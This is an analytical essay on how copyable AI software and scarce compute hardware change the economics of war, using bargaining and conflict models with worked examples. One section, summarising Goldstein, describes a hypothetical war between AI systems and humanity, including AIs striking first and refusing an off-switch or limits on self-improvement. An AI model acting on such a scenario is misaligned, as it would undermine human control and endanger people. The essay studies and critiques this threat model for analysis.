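# Deterrence and the incentives for war when minds and assets can be copied as software

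## What violence destroys and what can be copied

Deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would lose more than it gained. Part of that loss is the damage an attacker does to the thing it wants. Rich countries owe much of their wealth to human capital, the skills and knowledge that are lost when the people who hold them die, flee or refuse to work. Many writers on war have concluded that force is a poor way to get rich from a skilled society, and some consider this one reason rich countries seldom try to conquer one another.

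Nobody can restore a dead engineer from a copy, but owners can restore the artificial intelligence (AI) programs that now do part of an engineer's work. As more skilled work moves into software, an attacker who wrecks a city may destroy less of what made the country productive. The computing hardware that runs the software becomes a more valuable target to seize or destroy. Whether war becomes more attractive depends on which of these assets an attack can reach and what the attacker wants with them.

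### The claim that conquering a skilled society does not pay

The British writer Norman Angell made an early version of the argument before the First World War. Project Syndicate's *The Great Illusion* summarises him as saying that even the winners of a long industrial war end up poorer than if they had stayed at peace, because many of their people are dead, much wealth has been destroyed, and confiscation has damaged the rule of law on which industrial prosperity rests.

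Later versions of the argument focus on knowledge. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in Time in 2017 that the United States lost 13,000 soldiers taking California and much of the present Southwest from Mexico in 1846–48. He argued that an invader could not seize Silicon Valley's wealth in the same way, because it consists of technical and institutional knowledge, and "you cannot conquer knowledge through war." A commentary in The Hill reaches the same conclusion from World Bank estimates for 2014, which put 9 percent of the world's wealth in natural capital such as land and oil, 27 percent in physical capital such as roads and factories, and 64 percent in "intangible capital". The last figure overstates what an invasion would destroy, because besides education it covers institutions and methods such as double-entry bookkeeping, which an invader can learn from a book.

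*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, by the political scientist Stephen Brooks (1999), describes how an economy that depends on skilled people would lose value under conquest. Unlike land, skilled people can leave, and the most skilled usually have the best access to international transport. Brooks put less weight on flight, because a fast and ruthless invader can close the borders first, than on the limits to what a conqueror can carry home. Victors used to ship back food stocks and machinery. The Soviet Union did take German scientists after the Second World War, but nobody can usefully move a whole skilled workforce, and machines lose much of their value without the workers who know how to run and service them. Investors also hold back the risk capital that new products need, because an invader cannot credibly promise to leave property alone.

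In his 1996 book *Does Conquest Pay?*, Peter Liberman argued that modern societies are, if anything, easier to exploit. He reasoned that a sufficiently ruthless occupier can suppress resistance, that modern technology helps it watch people, and that a population that no longer farms has to work or starve. Brooks, responding to Liberman, agreed that a conquered population might not resist, but argued that the gains from conquest would shrink even if it stayed quiet. He did not think any one of his reasons was decisive.

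### Three ways in which loss deters

Both men asked only whether an occupied economy yields a profit once the conqueror controls it. They set aside the costs of the fighting and of retaliation by others, and Liberman accepted that conquest is typically unprofitable once those are included. A potential attacker has to include them. Loss can therefore deter in three ways, each affected differently by copying: the attacker may ruin the prize, lose its own people, or suffer retaliation against what it values.

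The prospect that war will destroy the prize restrains only an attacker who wants to use it. In models of war as failed bargaining, the destroyed value is something both sides could have divided under a peaceful deal. But a state that mainly wants a weaker rival has no reason to mind the destruction, and may even count it as a gain.

Deaths on the attacker's own side count against war whatever the prize is. Brooks lists the public's growing resistance to war among the drawbacks that leaders of advanced states have come to face. Software could make this less of a deterrent, and The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* gives two reasons. The first is that a program costs nothing to replicate, though somebody still has to build the drone or server it runs on. The second is that a war that begins in computer networks may look as though it will stay there, with fewer human casualties,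 but leaders who expect this may be wrong.

Retaliation depends least on where the victim keeps its skills. In his Time essay, Harari observed that any prize big enough to justify a world war for the winner would also justify the use of weapons of mass destruction by the loser, and that even a moderately capable cyber power could now cause train collisions and blackouts in the attacker's own cities. The deterrent effect depends on whether the attacker could lose something it cannot get back. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) imagined an attacker with almost nothing irreplaceable to lose. Its population consists of emulations, hypothetical programs that each reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work, and they accept deletion for the good of the group. Retaliation that destroyed 90 percent of them would be tolerable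 because copies would replace them, though only as new hardware was built with the spoils.

### The parts of a software worker

The forum post *AGI and war* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software about as capable as people across most intellectual work, would reverse an old argument against war. People are now the most valuable thing a country has, so war means "destroying exactly the thing you'd want to steal." Once AGI is cheap, the post argues, wages fall to the cost of running it and people live off their property, which is easy to steal. In the post's example, the United States annexes Mexico, kills the population, "meat and silicon alike", and runs more copies of its own AGI there, so it doesn't need Mexico's workers. The example is convincing partly because the prize is natural resources. An ore deposit survives bombardment, but a data center full of computer chips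 may not.

A software worker's program is a non-rival good, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less of it for others. Wiring maps of the fruit fly's nervous system illustrate this. The first version of an earlier map took 33 person-years of proofreading alone, according to Patrick Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). After the Janelia research campus released a newer map in 2026, hobbyists used it to build virtual flies that played video games, traded cryptocurrency and controlled a robot, all at about the same time, and none of them deprived the others of the map. Each of them did need a computer, though, and two people cannot both have full use of the same computer. An owner can also keep a non-rival file secret, and much of its commercial or military value may depend on rivals not having it.

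The non-rival part of an AI system is the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. A model of a trillion numbers stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. The owner can copy the file or send it abroad before an attack. An enemy can seize the file, but can destroy it only by reaching every copy. If that happened, the owner would have to train the model again, which typically takes months and a great deal of hardware. The saved state of an emulation could be copied in the same way, but if every copy were destroyed, retraining would not bring that particular person back.

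Backups protect their owner only if they are stored away from the originals. Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and in September the company concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026). Recovery can take hours or days when spare machines are available. It returns a software worker to its last saved state, so anything the worker learned or produced after that save is lost.

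Nobody can copy compute, meaning hardware and the processing time it supplies. An attacker can destroy chips or seize and use them, and their owner can evacuate them only slowly. Martin notes for the Council on Foreign Relations that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and immobile, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build. Refitting an intact building with chips already in stock may take months, while a new site with its own grid connection usually takes years. The wait has no clear end for some owners, such as the Russian company Yandex. In October 2026, Ukraine struck the data centres where Yandex ran its three supercomputers on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, and Russia cannot easily buy more of them.

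Computing also depends on electricity and cooling, which are just as physical as the chips and often more exposed. An attacker who cuts a power line or wrecks a substation stops the computing without damaging the chips. Crews can mend a line in days, but a large transformer commonly takes more than a year to arrive. An invader can use a power plant only by holding the ground it stands on.

The people who maintain this infrastructure are human capital in the old sense. They can leave, and training their successors takes years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many of its own engineers emigrated, which Martin counts among the causes of Russia's lag in AI. Brooks's point that machines lose their value without trained workers still holds for a data centre as long as it needs human technicians.

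### Seizure, sabotage and copy theft

Discussions of whether war is worthwhile tend not to distinguish between seizure, sabotage and copy theft, though copying affects each differently. Seizure is taking an asset by force to use it. Sabotage is damaging a rival's asset without taking it, whether with explosives or malicious code. Copy theft is taking a copy of software while the owner keeps the original.

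| Act | Where people hold the skill | Where software holds the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Workers may die, flee or refuse to work, and their machines lose value without them | The captor can run its own software on the captured hardware, provided the hardware survives and still works |
| Sabotage | Killing or scattering the staff removes the skill for years | The owner restores the software from a backup, but lacks computing time until it finds or builds other hardware |
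| Copy theft | A spy can take documents or recruit a few experts, but cannot duplicate a workforce | The thief gets the whole worker; the owner still has it but is no longer the only one |

The proviso in the first row matters because shelling can break servers as easily as it kills engineers, and the maker or owner may have built in a remote lock that makes captured equipment useless. An owner with some warning can also delete the local weights. Deleting them would frustrate an invader who came for the model, but hardly one who already has a good model and needs more machines to run it on.

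Sabotage is less effective against a well-backed-up program than against scarce hardware, so a saboteur has reason to target chips and substations. Stealing a copy of a program destroys nothing, so the thief doesn't risk ruining what it wants. A state that wanted only a rival's know-how could take it without fighting, which would give it less reason to invade. It would still need compute to run what it had stolen, and if it could not buy enough, it might be tempted to seize the rival's data centres.

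### What software workers can do in late 2026

How much of this applies now depends on how much skilled work software does. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His standard leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and most jobs involve more than computer work.

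AI models do less well in tests on whole pieces of office work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models averaged 65 percent. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

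AI models fall furthest short of human experts on work that can't be checked automatically. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. For now, the people who decide what is worth working on have skills that can't be restored from a backup. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes model abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

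Human emulation does not exist. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* defines it as replicating the functionality of the human brain in software, and expects it to be feasible this century unless other forms of AI come first and change the course of events. Strictly, an emulation reproduces both behaviour and the architecture that produces it, so a chatbot that writes like a person does not qualify. Researchers have basic models covering nearly all the neurons of a roundworm and of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), they expect full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and a human one probably in a few decades.

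The virtual flies of 2026 fall well short of uploads. "We have not uploaded flies," Mineault wrote. A wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells. The virtual fly that played a rhythm game had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute expects that emulating one would take roughly an entire data centre. If that data centre were destroyed, a backup of the mind could not run until its owner had another.

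## Theory of bargaining: how the destruction of value deters an attack

Political scientists often treat war as a destructive way of dividing something that two states could have divided peacefully. This lets them compare the effects of a ruined prize, dead soldiers and a surviving backup in the same terms. Because fighting leaves less to share than a deal would, an attacker's hope of profit is not enough to explain a war. An explanation must also show what kept the two governments from making a deal.

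### Deals that both sides prefer to war

The standard version of the argument comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). States A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it otherwise. Whoever wins, A loses cA from the fighting and B loses cB. A therefore expects p − cA from war, and B expects 1 − p − cB. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight. The peaceful divisions between those two limits, which both sides prefer to war, form the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so a range exists as long as these losses add up to more than zero.

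In Fearon's illustration, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. This result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be split finely enough.

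Both costs are measured relative to the value of winning, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs even if neither expects much damage. A skilled society that would lose its engineers under occupation deters attack partly in this way, because an attacker would gain less by using the same army.

In the basic model of Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), war destroys a share d of the disputed territory's value, whoever wins, and has no other cost. If A wins with probability p, it expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and the bargaining range for A's share runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. With even odds and a fifth of the value destroyed, A would accept any share above 40 percent, and B would concede any share below 60 percent.

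A's threat to fight is credible only if p(1 − d) exceeds the share that A already holds, so heavy destruction can leave A with no credible threat. When the threat is credible and both sides know all the numbers, B should concede just enough to raise A's share to p(1 − d). A is then no worse off than if it had fought. B keeps all the value that war would have destroyed, so it prefers this to war however large the concession is.

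### Why states fail to agree

Fearon found three logically sound reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide.

A government knows more than its rival about its own army and its willingness to fight. It could share this information, but it can also gain by exaggerating, so the rival has reason to doubt what it says. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, while the German state secretary was expecting "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan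 had better intelligence and a much improved army, but it could not prove this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

Under this kind of uncertainty, greater destruction can make war less likely as well as change the terms of peace. Suppose an attacker, A, and a defender, B, have even odds of winning a prize of 100. Apart from any damage to the prize, fighting costs A 10, and A knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, which B either accepts or fights over. If war would destroy 20 of the prize, A does best by demanding 65, and B fights only if its own cost is below 5, a one-in-eight chance. If war would destroy only 10, A's best demand is still 65, but B has less reason to give in. It fights whenever its cost is below 10, so the chance of war doubles to one in four. Once the expected destruction reaches 30, A's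 best demand is one that B always accepts.

Private information is a poor explanation of long wars. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually have a good idea of each other's strength. He also argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after it became more certain about Hitler and concluded that it would rather fight him than give him what he wanted.

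Some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne that two princes both claim. Fearon doubted that indivisibility mattered much in practice, because states can add money or concessions on other issues. Powell classed it as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. If A would win an indivisible prize in a war with probability p, the two sides could instead hold a lottery that gives A the prize with the same probability, and both would avoid the destruction of a war. They fail to do this because the loser of the lottery could still attack.

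A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. This can lead to preventive attack, in which one side attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is about to rise by an amount Δ. Whatever A promises today, it will use its new strength to demand more tomorrow, and B can avoid that by fighting while its odds are better. In Powell's model, if both sides care enough about the distant future, B is sure to attack when Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the value that war destroys. The rise needed to meet this condition is just over 11 percentage points if war destroys 10 percent of the value, and about 43 points if it destroys 30 percent.

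B can reason this way without fearing an invasion. Fearon stressed that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. He also suggested that the rising state could avert war by limiting or handing over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let one another take compensating territory. Software might make such transfers easier, because a state can give away a copy of a program and keep its own, though it cannot take the copy back.

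Some concessions themselves create a commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use the advantage to press for more. Ceding compute could create the same problem, since the machines that earn money can also do military work. In later work by Fearon that Powell discusses, the two sides never fight if small transfers of territory cause only small changes in military odds, but they may fight over a mountain pass that changes the odds all at once. A country can hand over chips a few racks at a time, but handing over a chip factory could change the odds suddenly, as ceding the pass would.

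A large enough advantage to striking first has a similar effect. If A's chance of victory is pf when it attacks first and ps when it is attacked first, no peaceful division is stable once pf − ps exceeds cA + cB. Each side would prefer a settlement to a war without surprise, but neither can credibly promise not to launch a surprise attack. Fearon doubted that an advantage this large explained even the outbreak of war in 1914. He thought it more plausible that smaller advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make other bargaining problems worse. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his account to states racing to build advanced AI, and emphasizes commitment problems more than private information.

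None of this predicts which disputes will end in war. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The basic model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war if victory makes it more likely to stay in power, even when a deal would be better for the country as a whole.

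### Producing or fighting

These models mostly take each side's military strength as given, whereas economists who study conflict ask how much each side will spend to acquire it. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews this work, in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over them. If the sides hold quantities of arms G₁ and G₂, the usual formula for the first side's chance of victory is G₁ᵐ/(G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ), where m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. With m = 1, a side with twice its opponent's arms has a two-thirds chance of winning.

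In the simplest case, two equal rivals compete for a fixed prize, and each spends m/4 of the prize's value on arms. If the prize is worth 100 and m = 1, each spends 25 to keep an even chance of winning and expects a net gain of 25. Both would be better off sharing the prize unarmed, but if one side had no weapons, the other could take everything with very few. Both sides arm more when the prize is worth more to the winner.

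In a fuller version, the rivals fight over everything they produce. Two equally productive sides then each spend m/(m + 1) of the average of their resources on arms, or half when m = 1. If one side starts with 120 and the other with 80, each spends 50. The poorer side spends a larger share of its resources on arms because it gains more from fighting than from producing, and it ends up with an equal chance of taking the total. Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Garfinkel and Skaperdas caution that this equality does not hold in every model of production.

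The more productive side makes fewer weapons, because it gives up more output for each one. If one side is four times as productive as the other and m = 1, it arms half as much and wins only one time in three. *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) found the same inverse relation between a side's power and its resources, when those resources are valued by what they produce, but also found that conflict is not inevitable without property rights. Copy theft would change the balance in this model, because a backward state that stole its rival's software would become more productive and so give up more output by diverting machines to war. In practice rich states often out-arm poor ones, so the result is best read as a description of incentives.

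Economies that mix producing and raiding may not last. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) finds that they are sustainable only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise they dissolve into formless disorder or give way to something more organised, such as a hierarchy. Hausken's *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (2006) got the opposite result by including the collective action problem, in which each member of a group would rather leave the fighting to others. The mix of producing and raiding then survived even when fighting was highly decisive. An army made of copies of one obedient program might not have a collective action problem, in which case Hirshleifer's model would fit it better.

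### A territory worth 100

An invented example shows what copying changes. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to whoever controls it, with 60 of that coming from its people's skills, 25 from equipment, and 15 from land and energy. War would destroy 70 percent of the skills, because people would die or flee, and 40 percent of the equipment. The attacker would win with probability 0.7. Whoever won, the attacker would lose 40 and the defender 20 from the fighting itself.

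The surviving prize is worth 48, with 18 from skills, 15 from equipment, and 15 from land and energy. The attacker's expected gain is 0.7 × 48 − 40 = −6.4, so it does not attack.

If freely copied software does the skilled work instead, machines are the scarce input, so the 60 that skilled people used to earn goes to the owners of hardware, which is now worth 85. War still destroys 40 percent of the hardware, leaving 51. With the land and energy, the surviving prize is 66, and the attacker expects 0.7 × 66 − 40 = +6.2. The attacker expects a gain even though its army is no better than before, because the most valuable part of the territory is now hardware rather than skilled people, who can die or flee.

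In a third case, a remote lock disables the hardware on capture. If the attacker wins, it gets only the land and energy, worth 15, so its expected payoff from attacking is 0.7 × 15 − 40 = −29.5. If the defender wins, it can still use whatever hardware survives.

| | Skills in people | Skills in software, hardware usable | Skills in software, hardware locked on capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving prize for a victorious attacker | 48 | 66 | 15 |
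| Attacker expects from war | −6.4 | +6.2 | −29.5 |
| Defender expects from war | −5.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both together expect from war | −12 | +6 | −29.7 |
| Both together have in peace | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Least that would buy the attacker off | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |

The last three rows matter most for the chance of war. Peace leaves the two sides with 100 between them, and war never leaves them with more than 6, so a deal that both prefer exists in every case. The first effect of copying is to raise the amount that the attacker can extort. The attacker has no credible threat against a territory of skilled people and gets nothing, but it can credibly demand at least 6.2 from a territory of machines. It might get far more if it could make a single final demand, because the defender expects slightly less than nothing from fighting. In reality, most peoples would fight for their independence, but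 the example assigns it no value.

War still requires a failure of bargaining, and copying can make one more likely. Powell's condition for preventive attack, Δ(1 − d) > d, gives a rough measure, where Δ is the rise in a rival's chance of victory and d is the share of value that war destroys. It omits the one-off cost of the armies, which matters little to a state that cares about the distant future. When the skills are in people, war destroys 52 percent of the value, so the rival's chance of victory would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. With software and usable hardware, war destroys 34 percent, and a rise of about 52 points is enough, though that is still a huge shift. The condition treats the destruction as permanent, but the faster an owner could rebuild its hardware, the smaller the required shift would be.

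The larger prize also encourages arming. If the two sides competed for the surviving prize in the simplest contest model with m = 1, each would spend 12 on arms in the first case and 16.5 in the second.

Whether the attacker gains or loses depends on the numbers in the example, some more than others. The attacker can expect to gain only if the chance of victory is above 83 percent against the skilled population, or above 61 percent against usable hardware. If the fighting destroyed slightly more than half of the hardware instead of 40 percent, the attacker would lose again, and this may well happen because servers are fragile. Even an imperfect lock could deter an invasion, since the attacker would need to be about 83 percent sure of defeating it to break even. The example also assumes that the attacker already has software as good as the defender's, or has stolen a copy.

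### When destruction is the aim

Unlike a conqueror, a saboteur captures nothing. Suppose that a missile strike costs the attacker 10 and destroys 40 percent of the territory's hardware, a loss of 34 to the rival. An attacker that cares only about its own wealth is 10 worse off. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the attacker gains from the rival's loss, for example because the rival will be weaker in a later dispute. If the attacker values each unit of the rival's loss at 0.3 units of its own wealth, the strike is just worthwhile (34 × 0.3 = 10.2).

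Even then, a better deal exists in principle. If the rival handed over the same hardware, it would still lose the machines, and the attacker would gain them. But the rival may be unable to prove that it has no more hidden elsewhere, or to promise credibly that it won't build replacements, which would leave the attacker with a commitment problem.

Powell describes another motive that fits sabotage well. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying for it indefinitely. In his model, if both sides care enough about the future, at least one prefers war when fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on arms to keep the peace. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government."

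This motive is weaker if the damage does not last. If the rival has backups, the attacker saves on defence only until replacement machines are running. A strike on a rival's AI project might only delay it, though the delay could still be very valuable to a state that expected to use it to pull ahead.

### War between AIs and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to war between humans and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as people. They would not need a state, since they could also fight something like a civil war. Goldstein accepts that both sides would normally prefer a deal, but argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong.

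Bargaining could fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to see how they reach their decisions, and there has never been a war between AIs and humans to learn from. Goldstein recognises that this difficulty alone would not make the two sides disagree. He adds that AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, that people may be overconfident because they think of AIs as docile tools, and that both sides have reason to bluff.

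A shift in power can also lead to war. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may come to improve themselves. Humanity could not rely on a bargain with a party that would soon be much stronger, so it might attack first, or the AIs might strike early because they expected an attack. Compromise would be hard on the points that matter most, such as whether AIs may improve themselves or must accept an off-switch, because any concession on these points would change the balance of power.

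Goldstein's remaining cause, a lack of shared limits, explains why such a war might escalate. Enemies often limit a war by tacitly agreeing on an obvious line, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points, and they work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, in which case humans could not protect their own civilians by threatening the other side's.

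In Fearon's account, fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who will win, and disagreement from different ways of reasoning or from overconfidence is a failure of rationality. Goldstein says he assumes that both sides act largely rationally, yet two of his three reasons for expecting disagreement are failures of rationality in this sense. Only bluffing fits his assumption. The danger may still be real, but it then rests on claims about human and machine psychology that the bargaining model cannot support.

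The other objection concerns focal points. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side does best by matching the other, and both do better if they match on limits. Fearon thought that two states could easily solve this kind of problem by talking, and Powell considered coordination failure a weak explanation of war at best. Their criticism applies less to Goldstein's argument, because he uses coordination failure to explain escalation, and communication is harder once fighting has begun. But AIs and humans could agree on limits in advance, and Goldstein himself suggests a way to do this, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard. They would publish "price lists" that match each human city to a computing cluster. The lists would work because AIs that can restore themselves from copies still have hardware to lose.

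Goldstein also misstates the bargaining range. He puts its upper end at (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's payoff from war. In his example of even odds and 20 percent destruction, both ends would be 0.4, leaving no range. Powell's formula gives a range from 0.4 to 0.6. The error doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

Goldstein's other proposals include better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on their growth, trade between AIs and people, and a physical territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. Trade would give both sides more to lose. A territory would have a recognisable border, but by Fearon's reasoning it could also be a source of military power, so granting it might cause the shift in power that humanity feared. All of these proposals are for AIs of roughly human strength. Goldstein sets aside dramatically stronger systems, because they would lose so little in a war that they would have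 no reason to bargain.

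## Theory of scarcity: what there is to seize when computing time is the limit

If software did a country's skilled work, the country's hardware would be worth conquering only if the income that skilled people used to earn went to the owners of the machines. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) gave a reason to expect this shift in income, using a thought experiment about emulations, which he called uploads.

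### Why copied workers earn little more than their running costs

Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who hears that someone will pay to make a copy of her. The copy would have her skills but not her possessions or her job. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to pay for its computer and a life she considers worth living. If lawyers earn well above that level, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Pay falls as new copies compete with existing lawyers, until it reaches the lowest amount that any willing lawyer will accept. Most emulated lawyers could refuse to be copied without changing this result, because a few willing ones are enough if they don't collude to keep pay up. Much of the profession might end up as copies of one person.

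Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for an emulation's wage: the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two emulations to compete for the job. If training costs $1 million and 10,000 copies share it, each has to earn back only $100. Human lawyers can't split the cost this way, because each has to go through law school.

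The argument also applies to AI models, except that the owner decides how many copies to run. But the argument depends on competition. Hanson noted that a family of copies might limit its own numbers to keep prices up and recover the cost of training, and a company with the only capable model could do the same. The profit would then go to whoever held the weights, until a competitor built an equally good model or stole a copy.

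The blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* illustrates what a thief could gain. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, anyone who secretly runs a copy makes $90 a year from it. That profit disappears once wages fall to $10, so copy theft should pay best while few people have the program. After that, a thief's profits depend on having hardware.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts the argument into a growth model. Output is Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Mᶜ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour includes both people and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines are too expensive to build, wages rise with output per person. Once investors build them, a machine worker has to earn the same return as an ordinary computer, so the wage must equal P(i + f), where P is the price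 of a computer, i is the interest rate and f is the rate at which the price is falling. With a steady interest rate, wages then fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years in Hanson's example.

Total output grows much faster because the number of workers can increase as fast as anyone can make the hardware. With Hanson's figures, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. People could still become richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, but their income would come from property, which an invader can take more easily than skills.

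### An economy that runs on compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Pascual Restrepo (2025) worked out where income goes once AGI can do every job. He assumes that computers can eventually do each kind of work with a finite amount of compute, that the supply of compute grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling every input doubles output. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines, so "compute" here also covers the energy they use.

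For each kind of work, the amount done is X = L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is compute, and α is the compute that replaces one unit of labour. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests food, energy, science and national security as examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and crafts, is supplementary. In the long run, all bottleneck work is automated. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only because they do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

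If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches Y = v(Q + E), where Q is now the total supply of compute, v is the output from one unit of it, and E is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do. A worker whose job would take 100 units of compute to reproduce earns 100v, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income is E/(Q + E), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows.

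The plus sign is the important part of the formula for a conqueror because it means that most output can survive the loss of skilled people. Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's output. Suppose that each has an exponent of one half, as in Y = √(Q × H), where H is the amount of human skill. An invasion that kills or drives away 90 percent of the skilled people then cuts output by 68 percent, even if every machine survives. After AGI, the contributions of people and machines are added together, so if machines supply 99 percent of the effective work, losing the same 90 percent of people cuts output by only 0.9 percent.

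The long-run limit Restrepo describes is far off by the figures he cites. He uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By that measure, all the computers of 2023 matched between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Matching 8 billion would take another 16 to 23 doublings of capacity. These figures are a poor guide to when the limit would be reached, because a program may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

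The protection that skilled people give a country may grow before it disappears. In one of Restrepo's scenarios, compute is plentiful and progress in algorithms sets the pace of automation. The tasks that only people can do may then become more valuable and better paid as everything around them speeds up. Pay drops suddenly when software takes over the last of those tasks. A country with enormous data centres and a few thousand irreplaceable technicians might therefore lose more from an invasion than a country does today, until it no longer needed the technicians.

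### A prize that cannot emigrate or strike

In Restrepo's limit, an invader would want chips, the power plants and land that serve them, and the factories that make them. Unlike workers, these assets can't emigrate or go on strike. Many of the chips are also in known places. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites that together held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

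According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one. A government that wanted to seize a lot of compute would have to take it from a nuclear power or settle for smaller clusters in countries less able to defend them.

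The two models disagree about how much of the income chips would earn. In Restrepo's formula, compute earns nearly everything because nothing else is scarce except human skill. In Hanson's example, computers and machine workers together earn 27 percent of output and other capital earns 50 percent. The exponents leave the remaining 23 percent unassigned, and land is an obvious candidate for it. In a talk described in *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek said that for most of history land was the bottleneck and people were disposable, that the Industrial Revolution reversed this, and that AI may reverse it again. If it does, an attacker might want a river that can power and cool data centres more than the data centres already beside it.

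### Replacing the population

The forum post in which the United States annexes Mexico and replaces its people with copies of an American AGI takes this reasoning further than either economist. It adds that the conqueror would lose little trade, since the copies would produce what the inhabitants used to sell.

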